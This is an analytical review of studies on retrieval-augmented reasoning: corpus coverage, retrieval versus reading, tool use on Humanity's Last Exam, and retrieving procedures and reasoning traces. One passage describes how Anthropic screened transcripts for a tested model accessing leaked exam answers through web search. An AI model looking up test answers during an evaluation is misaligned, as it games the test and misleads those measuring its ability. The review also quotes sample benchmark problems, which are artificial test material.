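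Chen and colleagues also added about 9.7 million general web pages, chosen for educational value, to the collection. With the dense retriever, accuracy fell from 10.4% to 7.1% for Qwen3 32B and from 10.4% to 8.3% for Search-R1, a model trained to search. With BM25, both models improved by one or two points, perhaps because a larger collection gives BM25 a better estimate of which words are rare. The original documents already covered the questions, so the extra pages could do little except compete with them in the search results. The team didn't repeat this test with GPT-5, which might have found the relevant documents anyway by searching more.

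These results are a best case for a corpus because people collected its documents to answer the questions. *CORE* (2026) describes a stricter variant that uses ClimbMix, a web corpus of 400 billion tokens built independently of the questions. It keeps a question only if an automatic check, a separate agent and human reviewers all find that the corpus supports every hop. Most tests of general corpora do not check coverage hop by hop. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) lets the agent search the original BrowseComp-Plus files with terminal commands, without an index.

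### How well models read the right documents

Frontier models usually answer correctly when they have the right documents and the answer is short and checkable. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and both DeepSeek models scored at least 90% on CortexBench in the oracle condition. The two Gemini models did worse, especially on comparison questions. Questions with false premises can account for at most about ten points of their errors.

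Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, found a similar pattern in Tang and Yang's news questions, which need two to four facts from different articles. The top ten passages from one dense search included at least one needed fact for 82% of questions but all the needed facts for only 19%.

They then tested three models on 50 of these questions. With ten retrieved passages, GPT-5 answered 60% correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 48% and Gemini 3 Flash 44%. With every source article and 20 others in the prompt, they scored 86%, 82% and 78%. These prompts averaged about 241,000 characters, so the models could pick out facts from a lot of text.

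As Banerjee and colleagues point out, this comparison doesn't isolate reading, because the retrieval runs searched all 609 articles, while the other runs began with a much smaller set that was certain to include the right ones. The pilot is also small, and GPT-5's 26-point difference comes to 13 questions. Their retrieval system searched only once, without rewriting the query, so an agent might have closed part of the gap.

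Retrieving more text didn't remove the difference. With 200 passages, the prompt contained every needed fact for 90% of the questions, but GPT-5 still scored 76%, ten points lower than with whole articles. Some of that loss may come from cutting articles into passages.

The news questions are also easier than you would expect from their number of hops. Only 28% of the 50 questions had all their facts among the ten passages, yet GPT-5 got 60% right. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much of its score a model could get without connecting the facts. This share was as high as 96.7% for the news questions, but at most 23.6% for the paper's new set, which was built to resist shortcuts.

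Liu and colleagues wrote the new questions from groups of two to six passages, at least one of which came from a recent article outside the corpus. The corpus therefore can't fully answer them, and a good system should say so. Systems using GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o gave acceptable responses to only 23% to 28% of the questions, and performance fell as the number of hops rose. These systems also searched only once. An agent that searches repeatedly would have the added difficulty of deciding when to stop and conclude that the answer isn't there. CortexBench and BrowseComp-Plus don't test that decision because their collections always contain the evidence, but an agent using a general corpus to answer specialist questions would face it often.

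Even with all the source passages supplied, the best model Liu and colleagues tested scored only 31.9 on the new questions, compared with 84.4 on the news questions. The models were older, up to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the scores depend on matching the wording of reference answers that a language model wrote, so the true gap in understanding is probably smaller.

Research papers may also be harder to read than news. Banerjee and colleagues tested five frontier models on 38 answerable questions about language-processing papers, with the right paper and ten others available in every run. This time, the full-text and retrieval conditions used the same papers. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.70 out of 1 with the full papers and 0.57 with the best form of retrieval. Retrieval therefore accounted for 0.13 of the lost score, and reading, grading or unclear questions accounted for 0.30. The conclusion in the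 paper's title doesn't hold on this set, although 38 questions are too few to be sure.

### Humanity's Last Exam with tools

Developers also test frontier models on expert exams with and without tools. According to *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of Anthropic's results on that exam's 2,500 questions, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. Tools therefore added 7.9 points, less than a fifth of the 43.2 points the model missed without them, even though it could search the whole web. Labellerr's company blog post *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* reports that Claude Fable 5, a later model, scored 59.0% without tools. That is 2.2 points more than Mythos Preview without tools, so comparing a newer model with tools to an older one without them would overstate what the tools add.

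The 7.9 points are not all due to retrieval either. Besides searching the web and fetching pages, the model could run code, and it could work through as many as 3 million tokens by periodically condensing its notes. Running code helps avoid numerical errors that no retrieved passage would fix, like those GPT-5.4 made on fusion questions.

Running code can greatly improve a model's score even when the model already has the documents. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 29.8% on 100 tasks about PDF files and up to 87.6% when it could use Python. Code probably helps less on exam questions, but a score "with tools" can't be read as a score with retrieval, because some of the gain may come from code.

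Leaked answers could make searching look more helpful than it is. Anthropic blocked known sources that discuss the exam, had Claude Opus 4.6 review every transcript, and marked an answer wrong if the model being tested was confirmed to have accessed a leaked one. This should catch obvious copies, though a reviewer could miss a page that paraphrases a question.

To measure what retrieval adds, a test would have to compare runs with and without search, giving the model access to code and the same amount of working space in both. Using a fixed corpus would also make it possible to compare retrievers, as in BrowseComp-Plus, and would prevent the model from looking up the exam's answers.

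## Retrieving worked solutions instead of facts

Running code can prevent numerical errors, but others happen because the model doesn't know how to approach a problem. Retrieval could help with these if the corpus contained methods, such as theorems, solved examples or records of how another model reasoned.

Two 2026 studies built corpora of this kind and got better results with them than with ordinary documents. In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026) raised the average accuracy of three models on mathematics, science and coding tests from 50.0% to 59.8%. About half of that gain came from making more attempts at each problem.

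### A problem and the theorem that solves it

Shakya, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs*, give an example of a problem with a missing method. It says that x⁸ + 3x⁴ − 4 is the product of polynomials p₁(x), …, p_k(x), which have integer coefficients and can't be factored further, and asks for p₁(1) + … + p_k(1). The first step is

x⁸ + 3x⁴ − 4 = (x⁴ + 4)(x⁴ − 1)

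The second factor splits into (x² + 1)(x + 1)(x − 1). The first looks as if it can't be split, and a model that stops there gets 5 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 9. But the Sophie Germain identity,

a⁴ + 4b⁴ = (a² + 2ab + 2b²)(a² − 2ab + 2b²)

splits x⁴ + 4 into (x² + 2x + 2)(x² − 2x + 2). These equal 5 and 1 at x = 1, so the right answer is 10.

A page on the identity would share almost no words with this problem. An exercise asking for the same sum for x⁸ − 1 would share nearly all of the problem's words, but it could mislead the model because its factor x⁴ + 1 can't be factored further. Searching for x⁴ + 4 would lead to the identity, but that expression appears only after the first step, much as "anisole" appears only in the paper on K-17.

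Su, Yen and colleagues (2024), in *BRIGHT*, tested retrievers on 1,384 queries of this kind, from subjects such as biology, economics, coding and mathematics. For the mathematics problems, a document counts as relevant if it uses the same theorem. *Adaptive Retrieval for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) calls the documents that BRIGHT asks for "bridge documents", since they often look unlike the query. One leading retriever scored 59.0 out of 100 on a standard set of retrieval tests but 18.3 on BRIGHT. (The measure, nDCG@10, is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.)

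### Training a retriever to find methods

In *ReasonIR*, Shao, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter dense retriever for such matches. Most retrievers learn from short factual questions. Queries in Natural Questions average 20 tokens, compared with 194 in BRIGHT. The team therefore used Llama 3.1 70B to write about 345,000 harder training examples, each with a query, a passage that helps and a passage that only seems to help.

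About 100,000 of these examples start from a real document. After reasoning about the field's background knowledge and typical problems, the model writes a question that makes sense without the document. It writes the misleading passage in a separate step. One question is about how night-shift workers' inability to sleep by day relates to the body's natural oscillations. The helpful passage is an encyclopaedia entry on circadian rhythms, which doesn't mention night shifts. The misleading one is about body temperature during night shifts. Word matching is still of some use here, because the entry's first sentence also contains "natural oscillation".

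For the other 245,000 examples, the model wrote both the query and the helpful passage, with queries of up to 2,000 words. These examples improved the retriever more than the hard questions did. Trained on public data alone, it scored 19.6 on BRIGHT. Adding the hard questions raised the score to 20.9, adding the long queries instead raised it to 23.2, and adding both raised it to 24.4. The real documents came from BRIGHT's own collection, which could have raised the scores, although Su and colleagues found that training on those documents made little difference to other models. ReasonIR no longer leads, as *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) lists a retriever half its size at 28.9.

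The next table shows how much the retriever helped with exam questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered the MMLU questions and Qwen2.5 7B answered the GPQA questions, with passages retrieved from a filtered version of MassiveDS. For the "rewritten" columns, the answering model first expanded the question into a longer query.

| Retriever | MMLU, original | MMLU, rewritten | GPQA, original | GPQA, rewritten |
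|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1 | – | 31.3 | – |
| Contriever | 72.0 | 72.8 | 36.4 | 31.3 |
| GritLM | 74.1 | 74.7 | 32.3 | 30.8 |
| Web search engine | – | – | 33.8 | 36.4 |
| ReasonIR | 75.0 | 75.6 | 38.4 | 35.4 |

ReasonIR added 3.9 points on MMLU and 7.1 on GPQA. But GritLM, which was not trained on hard questions, added 3.0 points on MMLU. The GPQA scores are consistent with the 198-question Diamond subset, where 7.1 points is 14 more correct answers. Contriever, a much smaller and older retriever, added ten correct answers. These results are weak evidence that training for reasoning made the difference. They could also understate the effect of that training, because ReasonIR searched a pool of passages that Contriever had chosen.

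Rewriting the queries lowered the GPQA scores of all three dense retrievers. Shao and colleagues suggest that the small answering model couldn't write good queries for such hard questions, whereas GPT-4 had written the ones that helped on BRIGHT. This is plausible, since the rewriting prompt asks for a draft answer and a wrong draft would misdirect the search, as a medical model's wrong guess of parvovirus did. But Llama 3.1 8B's rewritten queries raised ReasonIR's BRIGHT score to 28.0, nearly as high as GPT-4's did (29.9), and the rewritten GPQA queries helped the web search engine. The losses are also only three to ten questions, so some could be due to chance.

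Splitting BRIGHT queries into three shorter searches lowered GritLM's score from 20.4 to 17.3. When a solver lacks the method for a problem, there are often no separate facts to look up. Searching in rounds is more promising. In *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026), the average rating of answers written with one older retriever rose from 2.88 to 3.52 out of 5 between the first and third rounds.

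### A corpus of short procedures

Another approach stores each method with a question it answers, so that the search can compare one question with another. Wu and colleagues started from a public collection of solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and kept one solution for each of about 3 million questions, most of them in science. They used QwQ 32B to break each solution into general sub-questions and write a procedure of about 200 tokens for each sub-question. One sub-question is how to convert a number from base b to decimal, and its procedure explains place values. The corpus contains 32 million pairs of sub-questions and procedures.

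To search the stored procedures, the system inserts a sentence at the start of the answering model's reasoning, which leads the model to write a query for a similar but more basic problem. ReasonIR compares this query with the stored sub-questions, and the system adds the matching procedure to the model's reasoning as a hint. In the larger setup, the model makes three attempts with each of ten procedures. The system keeps eight of the 30 attempts, favouring short ones because models tend to reason for longer when they are unsure. The score is the average accuracy of those eight.

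The experiments tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, OpenThinker3 7B and Qwen3 32B on six sets of problems: the 2024 and 2025 exams of AIME (a US mathematics competition), MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and two sets of programming problems. The table averages accuracy over all models and tests. The two equal-computation scores come from making the same number of attempts without retrieval and keeping the shortest.

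| What the models received | 8 attempts | 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.0 | – |
| CompactDS passages | 43.7 | – |
| Google results | 51.1 | – |
| Summaries of whole solutions | 45.1 | – |
| Nothing, equal computation | 53.3 | 54.9 |
| Procedures | 58.0 | 59.8 |

The 19.5% improvement in the paper's abstract is relative and equals 9.8 percentage points. Half of that gain came from extra attempts and selection, and the other half came from the procedures. The runs that retrieved documents in this table had no selection step. When Wu and colleagues added one on three of the tests, runs with Google results averaged 47.4%, below the 50.1% without retrieval and the 53.4% with procedures.

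Lyu and colleagues found that CompactDS raised QwQ 32B's score on GPQA Diamond by five points, but in this study Qwen3 32B, a similar model, lost nearly seven points with it on the same questions. Prompts and settings may matter as much as the corpus.

Another test separated the effect of the procedures from that of the accompanying prompting. The model wrote a query as usual but received an empty result. On AIME 2024, OpenThinker3 scored 54.7% with the empty result and 75.8% with a procedure, so the text itself clearly helped. The DeepSeek model scored 55.5% and 57.5%, a difference of less than one problem in 30.

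The examples also leave it unclear how the hints work. One AIME problem is to find all bases b above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The hint shows how to convert both numbers, which gives b + 7 and 9b + 7, but it doesn't cover the harder step of noticing that b + 7 must then divide 56. In another example presented as a success, the model had to find the size of a school where 834 pupils, two-thirds of the total, take music. It received a procedure for dividing decimals but didn't use it, and instead multiplied 834 by 3/2.

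Facts and methods are also hard to separate. In a separate test, GPT-5.2 wrote a short paragraph for each problem, containing either relevant facts or a general plan. Averaged over six models, the facts added 7.8 points and the plans 9.4. Choosing the right fact can reveal the method. For example, a paragraph that states the Sophie Germain identity shows the model how to factor x⁴ + 4.

### A corpus of reasoning traces

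Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, used a simpler system. Their main corpus holds reasoning traces that an older model, Gemini-2-thinking, wrote while working on about 59,000 problems, 90% of them in mathematics. They stored the traces in 512-token pieces and also had a cheap model rewrite each trace as a list of steps, a core idea or a set of mistakes to avoid. The system searched once with an ordinary small encoder, using the problem as the query, and added the top three results to the prompt.

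The table averages the scores of GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026, GPQA Diamond, and 202 programming problems.

| What the models received | AIME | GPQA Diamond | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.8 | 77.3 | 53.5 |
| Wikipedia, standard set | 72.2 | 78.8 | 55.3 |
| CompactDS passages | 75.5 | 75.9 | 54.6 |
| Web search results | 72.8 | 74.7 | 55.4 |
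| Final solutions without reasoning | 77.8 | 78.8 | 58.1 |
| Pieces of raw traces | 85.6 | 78.6 | 55.9 |
| Traces rewritten as steps | 82.2 | 79.6 | 56.3 |
| Traces rewritten as core ideas | 85.0 | 80.0 | 54.9 |
| Traces rewritten as mistakes to avoid | 83.9 | 78.4 | 54.4 |

Traces helped far more than documents on AIME, but on the other two tests Wikipedia did about as well as the raw traces. Rewriting the traces didn't improve the AIME average, but it mattered more for weaker models. On MATH, raw traces changed the scores of four smaller models by between −2.5 and 2.2 points, while traces rewritten as lists of steps raised them by 6.8 to 13.6 points.

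Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for most of the AIME gain. With pieces of raw traces, it solved 48 problems instead of 32, while GPT-OSS-120B solved 51 instead of 47 and GPT-5 solved 55 instead of 52. The paper describes these scores as averages over eight attempts, but they are all whole numbers of problems, which such averages would rarely produce. If each score comes from one attempt per problem, GPT-5's gain could easily be chance.

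A limit on output length may explain part of Gemini's larger gain. The models could write at most about 16,000 tokens, and in the paper's case study, all eight of Gemini's attempts without retrieval stopped in mid-sentence. With retrieved lists of mistakes, it solved the problem in seven of eight attempts. But the excerpts shown contain only general warnings, such as not to assume extra structure, and don't mention multiplying the counts from independent blocks of numbers, the idea that solves the problem. The retrieved text may have helped Gemini finish within the limit without giving it the method.

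A run with a higher limit would test this, but the study didn't include a comparison with equal extra computation. With the best rewritten traces for each test, GPT-5's average cost per question fell from 1.22 to 1.04 cents, so more computation while answering can't explain its gain. Gemini's cost rose. These figures exclude the cost of generating the traces.

### Letting the model decide when to search

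Shakya and colleagues state in the full title of their paper that adaptive retrieval helps "mostly if it's not used". They tested Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH-500, using two mathematical corpora, one of them a collection of questions with solutions. The model either reasoned without retrieval, received the results of one search before it started, or could search at any point while reasoning.

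Requiring a search lowered accuracy from 82.1% to 75.8% on GSM8K and from 44.2% to 42.4% on MATH-500. Optional search raised accuracy to 83.2% on GSM8K and 50.6% on MATH-500. The next table uses the paper's counts to compare optional search with plain reasoning on the same problems.

| Problems | Number | Correct, plain reasoning | Correct, optional search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, model searched | 194 | 57 (29.4%) | 57 (29.4%) |
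| MATH-500, model didn't search | 306 | 164 (53.6%) | 195 (63.7%) |
| GSM8K, model searched | 92 | 73 (79.3%) | 65 (70.7%) |
| GSM8K, model didn't search | 1,227 | 1,010 (82.3%) | 1,033 (84.2%) |

On MATH-500, the whole gain came from problems on which the model never searched. Where it did search, it corrected 25 wrong answers and got 25 previously correct ones wrong. The paper highlights a 19.5-point gap between accuracy without a search and the plain-reasoning average, but that average includes the harder problems. On the 306 problems where the model didn't search, the gap is 10.1 points. Something in the optional-search prompt evidently improved the model's reasoning, but the experiment doesn't show what.

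The model's decision to search gives some indication of its confidence. On MATH-500, plain reasoning solved 53.6% of the problems that the model later chose not to look up and 29.4% of those it did. The model searched on 14% of the easiest problems and 60% of the hardest. A system could use this signal to decide when to pass a question to a stronger model. But the signal was of little use on GSM8K, where plain reasoning did nearly as well on the problems that led to a search as on the rest.

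A model can also search for something it already knows. In the factoring example, the model included the name "Sophie Germain" in its query for the factors of x⁴ + 4. It had already connected the expression with Sophie Germain's identity, so the search probably confirmed a method it half remembered.

### Methods, leaks or a stronger model's help

Leaked test problems could produce gains that look like transferred methods, because a procedure taken from a near-copy of a test problem would be an unusually good hint even with the answer removed. Arabzadeh and colleagues guarded against this better than most. Their source problems predate the AIME papers they used, and they removed any trace that overlapped with a test question by more than 5%, where Lyu and colleagues allowed 70% on the same measure. A reworded problem could still pass these filters. Their reported checks don't cover MATH, where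 leaks are a greater risk and where lists of steps raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 7.6 points. The same model had lost 1.8 points on MATH-500 with Shakya and colleagues' compulsory search.

If leaks were the main cause, the gains should be largest on the tests that have circulated longest. In Wu and colleagues' larger setup, retrieving procedures beat a baseline given equal computation by 10.7 points on AIME 2025, 5.5 on AIME 2024 and 1.8 on GPQA Diamond, which dates from 2023. This suggests that leaks were not the main cause, though the source collection was also released in 2025 and they acknowledge some remaining risk.

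A stronger model's help is harder to rule out as an explanation. DeepSeek-R1 is far larger than the models that received its procedures, and the main comparison doesn't include R1's own scores, so a user might do better by asking R1 directly. Wu and colleagues also tested an 8-billion-parameter Nvidia model that had probably trained on a version of the same solutions. For this model, procedures did no better than the same amount of computation without them on GPQA Diamond or programming, and only about half a problem better on AIME 2024. Without retrieval, it scored 65.8% on AIME 2024, above the 57.5% that the DeepSeek model of similar size reached with procedures. The two models differ in other ways, but models seem to benefit from R1's help at least as much through training as through retrieval.

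However, a stronger model doesn't always write more useful traces. Arabzadeh and colleagues had three models write traces for the same problems. GPT-OSS-120B is much better at AIME than Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet its traces lowered Flash's score from 53.3% to 45.0%, while traces from Gemini-2-thinking raised it to 80.0%. Flash may be better able to use reasoning written in the style of its own model family.

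Some methods probably do transfer, but they look more like general problem-solving habits than particular theorems. When Wu and colleagues limited the corpus to one field, procedures from programming helped more on AIME than procedures from mathematics. They suggest that habits such as splitting a problem into cases and checking each step carry over between fields. If so, a close match between problem and procedure may matter less than it seems. Giving the models randomly chosen procedures or traces would test this, but neither study reports doing so.
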